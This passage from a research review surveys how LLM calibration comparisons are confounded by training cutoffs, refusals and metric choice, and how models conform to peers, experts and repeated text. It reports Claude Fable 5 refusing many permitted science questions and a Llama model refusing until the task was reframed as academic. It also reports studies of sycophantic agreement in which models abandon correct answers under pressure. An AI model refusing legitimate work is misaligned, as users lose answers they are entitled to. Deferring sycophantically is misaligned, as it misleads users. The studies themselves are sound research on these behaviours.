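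The outcomes of all the questions were known by the time of the study. The latest training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) among the 15 models was August 2025. Of Douven's original 208 questions, 160 had resolved before September 2025, so their outcomes could have been in some models' training data. The other 48, together with 46 questions collected later, made a clean set of 94 that had resolved after every model's cutoff. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast.

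| Questions | Ten cloud models | Five small models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 208 | 0.254 | 0.345 | 35.8% |
| Clean 94 | 0.312 | 0.340 | 8.9% |

The gap shrank because the cloud models did worse on the clean questions, while the small models did about the same. If the clean questions had been harder, the small models should have done worse too. The 46 added questions don't explain the change either, since the gap was only 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set.

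Results for single models also support this view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44.2% of those that resolved later. It may have memorised some of the earlier outcomes, but news from the weeks before an event can also reveal the answer. In both cases, the advantage comes from the dates of the training data rather than from skill at forecasting.

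The ranking of the models changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place on the original questions to ninth on the clean ones, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53. Part of this change is probably due to chance, and Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking.

On the clean questions, both small and large models did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They were instructed to think only briefly and to rely on what they remembered. Two groups that both fail a test tend to look alike, so these results don't show that small models forecast nearly as well as large ones. A test that allowed searching and longer reasoning might separate them again.

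### Replies that do not fit the format

Researchers also have to decide what to do when a model doesn't answer in the required form. In Douven's experiment, Gemini Flash at first gave no readable probability for 88% of the questions, and Gemini Pro for 66%. A single follow-up request recovered most of the missing probabilities. Gemini Flash finished third of 15 on the original questions, but it would have been near the bottom if Douven had counted the unreadable replies as failures. Llama 3.1 8B at first refused to answer 22.6% of the questions because they were politically sensitive, but mostly complied once a short message described the task as an academic exercise.

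How a test scores refusals can matter even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5, which refused many science questions. When the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, the combination got 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and came second. Counting each refusal as a failure lowered the score to 55.6% and the rank to 94th. Neither score is a good measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first describes a service that switches models when one refuses, and the second describes Fable 5 alone but treats its refusals as wrong answers.

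Leaving out unreadable replies can bias the result. Of Ministral 3 8B's replies to the London reviews, 3% were unreadable, and the reviews affected were more positive than the rest. When the researchers excluded every Madrid review with an unreadable reply, the winner changed for the three-model panel but not for any of its members. The exclusion removed from the panel's data 43 reviews that two of the three models had labelled successfully.

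### Wording and the choice of metric

If small changes in wording often altered a model's confidence, any comparison based on one prompt would be suspect. Xia and colleagues tested 11 models and ten methods of measuring confidence on four sets of factual questions. They worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence scores where the answers had the same meaning. Their measure of robustness is

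robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of a question's confidence scores across the wordings

Slightly rewording the instruction typically changed stated confidence by only one or two percentage points, with a robustness of 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. P(True) varied more, by five to seven points. These small changes are evidence against the strongest form of the view that the measured difference comes from the test.

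However, high robustness isn't always a good sign. A model that writes "90%" after every answer is perfectly robust, but its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The rewordings were also mild. Larger changes to the prompt can shift confidence much more, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with ownership bias.

Changing the metric can reverse a ranking even when the prompt stays the same. Xia and colleagues added a measure called sensitivity, which is the difference in confidence between answers with different meanings minus the difference between answers with the same meaning. If a model gives 80% to every reply of "Paris" and 60% to every reply of "Lyon", its sensitivity on that question is 0.20. The measure doesn't depend on whether the right answer got the higher number. The table shows five of the ten methods on PopQA, averaged over the models.

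| Method | ECE | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Score based on the model's attention | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The attention score, which comes from the components that relate tokens to one another, has the best ECE in the table and the worst AUROC. The probe has good values for both, but its sensitivity is zero because its input doesn't include the answer. A researcher could defend any of three methods as the best by choosing the metric.

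Rankings of models can change for the same reason as these rankings of methods. In the restaurant experiment, GPT-5.2 had the widest lead and the steadiest London winner, while Ornith 35B's labels agreed best with the star ratings. When the metric is a model's judgement, as in the DeliberationBank study, weak agreement between the judge and people adds another source of error.

### What comparisons across families do show

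Some differences between models are too large to be explained by the sample of questions. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 medical exam questions, each in its original form and two rewordings, for 1,965 questions in total. For each question, the models chose one of four options and divided 100% confidence among the four. The table shows eight of the 12 models, all eight from 2024 or earlier.

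| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

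Gemini and Qwen2 72B answered the same questions with the same prompt and were about equally accurate, but Gemini was nearly 30 points more confident. Neither the sample nor a difference in accuracy can explain this gap. The prompt might still have suited one model better than the other.

A model's average confidence could match its accuracy even if the model was poor at recognising its own errors. Qwen2 72B's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but it was only two points more confident when right than when wrong. This difference was six points or less for every model.

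Omar and colleagues also report that less accurate models were more confident, with a correlation of −0.40. They calculated it across models and medical specialties, so each model contributed several related results. With only 12 independent models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

Newer figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions designed to challenge the best models. Models state their confidence with each answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, last updated in September 2026, uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This measure is not interchangeable with ECE. If half of a model's answers are off by 10 points and half by 70, its ECE is 40 points, but its RMS error is √((10² + 70²)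 ÷ 2) = 50 points.

Two entries on the leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but RMS calibration errors of 20 and 51. This error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the first model's average confidence was at most about 67%. The second model's error is consistent with stating about 97% confidence after nearly every answer. This is good evidence that strong models still differ in the confidence they state.

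Figures for named models are less complete. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50. The leaderboard lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% but doesn't include its calibration error.

Changes in calibration error over time are hard to interpret because accuracy has risen so much. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model in August 2025 got 25.3% right, with a calibration error of 50. The 2026 leader gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39. With the same gain in accuracy, a model that always gave its confidence as 90% would go from an error of about 65 to about 35 without becoming any better at recognising its mistakes.

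The way the exam selected its questions probably makes models look more overconfident than they are elsewhere. It generally included only questions that several leading models got wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. On a test that kept only the other 20, the model would be 80% confident and always wrong. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' errors.

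The other is mistakes in the answer key. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated this. If 30% of the key were wrong, a model that was right 95% of the time and reported 95% confidence would score only about 67%, so it would look overconfident by 28 points. The exam's makers have since released a version with corrections and some harder questions.

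Other results suggest that overconfidence is not a fixed trait of a model family, since the size of the error can change between generations and its direction can depend on the task. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two models had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 and other models were too cautious when forecasting.

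Chatbots also convey doubt in ways other than numerical confidence. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A few were clearly inconsistent from one occasion to another. A comparison that asked each question only once could have rated the same chatbot well or badly depending on the day.

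### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs enough questions, all of them newer than the latest training cutoff. For a model with accuracy p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points for 22 questions, 10 for 94 and 2 for 2,500. Douven recommends at least 200 to 300 clean questions, which would reduce the margin to between 6 and 7 points. When the task is to combine opinions, the number of people also matters, and researchers should resample both the people and the questions.

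The models should also face the same questions or the same crowd, and researchers should calculate the difference between them within each redrawn sample. Much of the luck then affects both models equally and cancels out. In London, neither GPT-5.2's lead nor Qwen 3.6 35B's was clearly different from zero on its own. But when the two models were compared on the same redrawn crowds, GPT-5.2's lead was 0.008 to 0.184 points larger than Qwen's, a range that excludes zero.

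Several prompts are better than one, especially if they differ in more than a few words. Researchers should run each model with its developer's recommended settings as well as shared ones, to show whether the shared settings put it at a disadvantage. They should count refusals and unreadable replies separately and give the results with and without them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to make its test public and auditable, which would let others check such decisions.

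Researchers studying confidence should report accuracy, average confidence and AUROC together rather than a single calibration error. Yang and colleagues showed that calibration errors depend on accuracy, so the most informative comparisons are between models that are about equally accurate on the same questions.

Comparing model families requires testing several models from each, of different sizes and generations. In the medical test, GPT-4's average confidence was 84% and GPT-4o's was 63%. A researcher who tested only GPT-4 would have found OpenAI's models almost as confident as Gemini, while one who tested only GPT-4o would have found them not much more confident than Qwen2 72B.

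## Do models weigh opinions by number, by source or by content?

Suppose three social media posts give 1962 as the year a town's library opened, while the council's website gives 1968. A model that counts opinions would answer 1962, and each extra post would make that answer more likely. A model that weighs sources would answer 1968, however many posts repeated the other date. A model that weighs content would compare the evidence, so it might answer 1962 if one of the posts quoted a newspaper report of the opening and the website gave only a date.

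A model can also mix these rules. Researchers tell them apart by changing one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the number of posts or the name of the source, and checking whether the answer changes. They usually invent the sources, so the experiments test how models respond to descriptions of other people's answers, not to real groups.

### When a majority deserves to be followed

Counting is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose only two dates are possible, both equally likely at first, and each source is right with probability r. By Bayes' rule, n independent reports of the same date multiply its odds by

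(r ÷ (1 − r))ⁿ

If each person posting is right 65% of the time, three independent posts multiply the odds of 1962 by (0.65 ÷ 0.35)³ = 6.4. If the council is right 80% of the time, its page multiplies the odds of 1968 by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds are 6.4 to 4 in favour of 1962, a probability of 62%, so the majority's answer is the better choice. But if two people copied the third, the posts count as one report, the odds become 1.86 to 4, and the probability of 1962 falls to 32%.

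The sources must also be competent. If r is below 0.5, as it might be for a popular misconception, each extra report makes the answer less likely to be correct.

Copying is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. Language models are not fully independent either. When *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time without seeing one another's answers.

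One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They used sources that were right 65% of the time and four levels of dependence between reports, so that they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Following the rule did not always bring the model closer to that probability. For example, treating two partly independent reports as one discards some evidence.

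### Larger majorities

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often gave a plainly wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. Each model first answered a question alone, then again as the last participant in a dialogue where up to nine others had given the same wrong answer.

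Llama 3 8B conformed more as the number of agreeing participants grew, on both factual questions and matters of opinion. When the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead, adding more of them hardly affected its accuracy, so their agreement mattered, not just the longer dialogue.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, August 2026) shows the same pattern in a larger, more recent test. It gave 23 open models peers' wrong answers to questions the models had answered correctly alone. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the models switched to the peers' answer. SimpleQA questions are short and factual, with no listed options.

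| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most gave it, but one was right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All four gave it | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All four gave it with great certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| All four gave it with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Four peers had more influence than one, but far less than four times as much. Four peers overturned only 14.7% of the MMLU answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. Some of the answers that models changed when peers disagreed were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping.

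A large group can also make a model distrust an answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested models on reasoning problems in a group with six other agents. In one version, the others gave wrong answers for five rounds and then the right answer in the final round. Llama 3 70B gave wrong answers to 69.9% of the final questions that it had answered correctly alone. This share fell to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three.

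Accuracy fell because the model rejected the crowd's answer, which was right in the last round, rather than following the crowd. It rejected that answer more often when more of the agents who had been wrong agreed. When the six agents gave a wrong answer in a single round, Llama 3 70B's error rate on such questions was only 14.7%.

For Qwen2 72B, one dissenter raised the error rate from 30.0% to 39.9%. The paper reports this for the version in which the peers were right at first and wrong at the end, but its main results list 30.0% for the version in which they started wrong. So it is unclear whether the dissenter made the model trust its peers more or less.

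Number matters much less when the group's answer is implausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (October 2026) had six commercial models fill in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times each, with one of four words. The models chose first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen the same word. The table shows how much ten participants raised the share of trials in which the models chose the group's word over their own favourite.

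| The group's word | Average rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| A word it never wrote, somewhat close in meaning | 24 |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 |

A model that only counted opinions would have moved towards the distant words too. The average rise also changed by less than 3 points between five participants and ten, and some models followed ten participants less often than five. Levelling off could be sensible if the models treated the participants as partly dependent on one another, but the results don't show that they did. Following the group also isn't always a mistake here, since several words can fit the same blank.

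### Experts, friends and other models

One way to test whether models weigh opinions by source is to keep the answer the same and change who gave it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that one to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. For each type of source, that answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when told that nine others had given it.

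| Task | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Questions needing several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, but that applies equally to both columns. Larger groups had more influence, though Bajaj and Tiganj consider the expert label more important than the group's size.

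They then had one human and one model disagree. This led a model to change its original answer on only 4% to 13% of questions. When it did change, it moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task. When the human was a friend instead, it moved towards the friend in only 28% to 40% of cases and towards the other model in the rest.

Deferring to experts brought no benefit in this experiment because the researchers had made the experts no more reliable than anyone else. The result shows that models use the "expert" label, but it doesn't show that using it is a mistake, since the models could not have known this and experts usually are more reliable.

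Some labels affect models despite having no bearing on whether an answer is right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group. When the models and peers had groups called just "Blue" and "Green", the models conformed 16.4% of the time to peers from their own group and 4.2% of the time to peers from the other.

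When the groups were humans and AIs, the models conformed to AI peers 17.4% of the time and to human peers 11.8% of the time. Bajaj and Tiganj similarly found that models sided with another model over a friend. The two studies suggest a preference for human experts, but not for humans in general.

The group labels also changed the effect of a dissenter. When a peer from the other group gave the right answer, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of group. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, where peers had no group labels, conformity was lower with a correct dissenter than with a unanimous group. A correct dissenter therefore doesn't reliably reduce conformity.

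### Repetition can outweigh the source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the number of opinions against their source. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer. Most models preferred governments to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts.

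The researchers next gave the social media side extra support in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved from the government towards social media.

| Support for the social media answer | Average movement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

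Every model came to prefer the social media answer with either of the first two kinds of support, but still preferred the government's answer with the third. A model that counted sources would have responded to the second account but not to a second copy from the same account. These models did nearly the opposite, so their apparent tendency to follow the majority was mostly a response to repeated text.

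That may also explain a puzzling result in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026). The study tested 56 versions of open models on questions the models could answer, adding a single endorsement of a wrong answer to each prompt. An expert's endorsement overturned the right answer 55% of the time and a random person's 46%, but an appeal to majority opinion did so only 21% of the time. The majority prompts mentioned a majority rather than repeating its answer several times. The prompts also differed in wording, so some of the gap may come from that rather than from number.

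Schuster and colleagues told the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, it cut the effect of repetition by about 78% when a government source was set against a social media account.

In November 2026, Metales and colleagues looked more closely at what counts as a repeat. Four models judged whether claims about invented people were true, based on reports from invented news outlets. The table shows the percentage of false claims the models accepted.

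| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no other information to judge them by. The table therefore shows how the models responded to the reports, not how well they detected lies.

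Llama 3.2 responded to copies only when they came from different outlets, while Phi-4 responded to both the copies and the outlets. Neither changed its answers significantly when told that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies best, accepting none of the claims when told this. But varied wording still partly swayed it, since it accepted 36% of the claims when the reports were worded differently and a note called them rewrites of one story.

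More copies did not always raise acceptance. Llama 3.2's fell from 71% with three copies to 44% with ten. Attributing the three copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets did not raise acceptance for any model, and lowered Phi-4's from 90% to 55%. This seems to conflict with the preference for established sources that Schuster and colleagues found. Perhaps coverage by three famous outlets is implausible to a model when the person is absent from its training data.

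Repeated evidence generally has diminishing effects. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that successive messages supporting an answer moved models by less than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition can still change a close decision, as it did in the choice between the conflicting tables.

### Does better evidence win?

A model that weighs content should respond to the quality of the evidence as well as the answer it contains. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy and average stated confidence on 200 science questions and 200 arithmetic problems.

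| Evidence in the prompt | Science: accuracy | Science: confidence | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 92.5% | 24.0% | 92.4% |
| True | 91.5% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| False | 67.5% | 87.5% | 16.5% | 88.3% |
| True, plus half as many false sentences | 90.5% | 97.7% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Irrelevant | 70.0% | 86.1% | 19.5% | 89.0% |
| Right answer for a bad reason | 88.0% | 90.2% | 54.0% | 83.0% |

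GPT-4o did almost as well with a mix of true and false evidence as with true evidence alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that models can filter out the false sentences. But there were twice as many true sentences as false ones, so a model that only counted the sentences on each side would also have done well.

The results with bad reasons are more informative. On the science questions, these reasons included guesses and vague memories that happened to be right, and GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly as high as with proper evidence. It seems to have accepted the answer with little regard for the reason. On arithmetic, where the working was wrong but the final answer was right, its accuracy was far below the 97% it reached with sound working. The flawed steps evidently made GPT-4o less likely to use the answer, so content mattered when it could check the steps. Both models are now more than two years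 old.

A model that can recognize a wrong answer may still adopt it when solving the problem. Kawada and Kellis had 12 models judge proposed answers in one set of trials and solve the same problems with those answers in the prompt in another. On one type of logic problem, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

Models also respond to wording that has little to do with evidence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed the same false statements in 19 ways. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and sentences phrased for a child were unusually persuasive. Reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive than most, which makes more sense, because a person who reports a belief doesn't necessarily share it.

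Studies conflict on whether models are swayed more by opinions expressed with certainty. In 2024 experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that confident peers were more persuasive than neutral ones, but Hussain and Nielbo found that certainty made peers less persuasive. In tests by De Marez and colleagues, a user who was "very sure" of a wrong answer overturned the model's answer 47% of the time, compared with 17% for a user who was very unsure. Models may treat a user's certainty differently from a peer's, but the studies also used different models and wording.

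Reasoning before answering seems to make models rely more on content. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, it cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels. Hussain and Nielbo tested whether a model that resisted wrong peers could still learn from right ones. Asking models to reflect on their answers helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. On MMLU subjects where the models could work out the answer, reasoning first helped them keep 7.2 points more of their right answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections.

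On the harder GPQA questions and SimpleQA's factual recall questions, reasoning reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A model can't judge a claim on its merits if it can't check the claim. In many of the experiments on the number and source of opinions, models had to answer immediately, so the results may overstate how much these cues affect models that reason first.

### What instruction tuning changes

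Most comparisons find that tuning makes models less conformist, even though it trains them to please people. Zhu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of their four models, and the tuned version conformed less in every case. The drop was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions already conformed little.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that tuning generally doesn't make models easier to sway. Du and colleagues found that tuned models were generally no more likely than base models to accept a false statement in the context. The exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version accepted such statements 18.1 percentage points more often than its base version. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models, using the kind of pressure that affected each model most. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five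 of the six exceptions had at most 4 billion parameters, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B.

De Marez and colleagues also explain how tuning could have this effect. They define a model's margin as

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Pressure lowers the margin, and the model switches answers when the margin falls below zero. Suppose a base model has a margin of 2, and an endorsement of a wrong answer lowers it by 3, to −1. The model then gives the wrong answer. If tuning raised the initial margin to 12 and doubled the effect of the endorsement to 6, the margin would only fall to 6 and the model would keep its answer.

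The measurements are similar to this example. Tuning raised the median margin by 10.75, and endorsements lowered the margin by 2.67 more after tuning than before. On the same questions, the share of answers that switched fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The tuned models favored their answers by a larger margin, but endorsements reduced that margin by at least as large a proportion.

Evidence from inside a model points the same way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads that most affected agreement in the tuned model had more than twice as much effect there as in the base model. Tuning can therefore strengthen the mechanism behind agreement while making the model less likely to give in.

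Post-training often makes token probabilities too extreme, but these extreme probabilities also help a model resist wrong opinions. De Marez and colleagues warn that correcting overconfidence might therefore make models easier to sway, though nobody has tested this yet. Their tuned models used a chat template and their base models did not, so the template may account for some of the difference between them.

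### Which family differences recur

Few rankings of model families are consistent across studies. Qwen2 7B had a low conformity rate in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But in Weng and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers from peers made it fail on 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The first study used exam questions and the second used reasoning problems, which are probably harder for a small model.

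Some patterns recur. Gemma 2 was among the most easily influenced models in both of those studies. In Weng and colleagues' tests, large Llama models were good at resisting peers who were wrong. In Du and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 models accepted fewer false statements than Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of similar size. But small Llama models can be very conformist. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.2 3B conformed 40.8% of the time without group labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. In two separate studies, medium-sized Qwen3 models were the clearest cases of tuning failing to help.

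Among commercial models, Google's Flash versions stand out for how easily they were swayed. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims from a single report, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the fill-in-the-blank test, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved furthest towards another word it often wrote itself, by 73 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 moved least, by 33. These are only two tests, on models from different generations, so they are weak evidence that Flash models in general are easily swayed.

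Size may explain part of the pattern. De Marez and colleagues found that size mattered more than family or tuning among models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses for each token, but their smallest model had 14 billion parameters in total. The more accurate models in their study conformed less on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.64. Larger models may therefore conform less mainly because they answer more questions correctly.

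### An experiment that would separate the three answers

No study has varied number, source and content independently in the same prompts. Such an experiment could start with two reports about an invented fact, one supporting answer A and the other answer B. The researchers would then make four changes, separately and together. The table shows which changes should move a model towards A under each rule.

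| Change to the prompt | Counts copies | Counts sources | Weighs sources | Weighs content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print A's report three times, from one source | Yes | No | No | No |
| Name three independent sources for one copy of A's report | No | Yes | No | No |
| Give A's source a better record of accuracy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Give A's report sounder evidence | No | No | No | Yes |

Metales and colleagues come closest to this design, but their reports all agreed and none had better evidence than another. Schuster and colleagues used conflicting reports, but the two sides always had equally good content.

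The prompts should be padded to the same length with unrelated text, and should state how reliable each source is and whether it copied another. Researchers could then compare each model's answer with the correct probability, as Shao and colleagues did, instead of counting every changed answer as a mistake. Testing base and tuned versions, with and without time to reason, would show whether post-training changes how a model weighs other opinions or only how firmly it holds its own.

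## How models revise their confidence when others disagree

Studies of group pressure mostly record whether a model changes its answer. A model can also keep its answer but become less confident in it, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much its confidence should drop.

### How far advice should move a model

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model picks one with confidence p, then hears from an adviser who is right with probability r and whose mistakes are independent of the model's. If the model is right, the adviser agrees with probability r. If the model is wrong, the adviser agrees only by making the same mistake, with probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule then gives

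confidence after agreement = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

confidence after disagreement = p × (1 − r) ÷ (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r)

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 0.56 ÷ 0.62 = 90%. If the adviser disagrees, it should fall to 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%.

The model's confidence falls 17 points after disagreement and rises 10 after agreement, although the adviser is equally reliable in both cases. The two changes are the same size in odds, because agreement multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 7/3 and disagreement divides them by 7/3. A model can therefore lose more confidence from disagreement than it gains from agreement without being biased.

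Disagreement brings a model's confidence in its answer below 50% only when its initial confidence, p, is lower than the adviser's reliability, r. The model should switch answers only in that case. An adviser who is right half the time should have no effect.

### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked each model which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then measured its confidence in its answer using its token probabilities, corrected with temperature scaling.

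A second prompt repeated the question and offered the chance to change the answer. It varied in three ways:

- The model's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".
- Another language model agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer.
- The prompt gave that adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

The experiment had 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely. They could also hide the model's first answer from it, which experimenters can't do with people because people remember what they said.

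Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. These averages include cases where the adviser agreed or gave no answer. In cases where the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively.

The researchers then compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the Bayesian figure. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, where a positive number means too much confidence.

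| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 21.0 |
| Agrees | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | 8.6 |

When Gemma saw neither advice nor its own answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 30 points too far. When Gemma saw both its answer and the opposing advice, as it would in an ordinary conversation, the two errors largely cancelled out. A model can therefore have roughly the right confidence after a challenge without weighing the challenge well.

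Gemma gave disagreement too much weight when its first answer was hidden. It switched more often than not if its confidence was below 77% and the adviser who disagreed was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. The threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. By Bayes' rule, the thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%.

### Other models and the size of the overreaction

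To measure overweighting, the researchers divided each change in confidence by the change given by Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The ratios below come from the conditions where the first answer was hidden.

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Ratio for opposing advice | Ratio for agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
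| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

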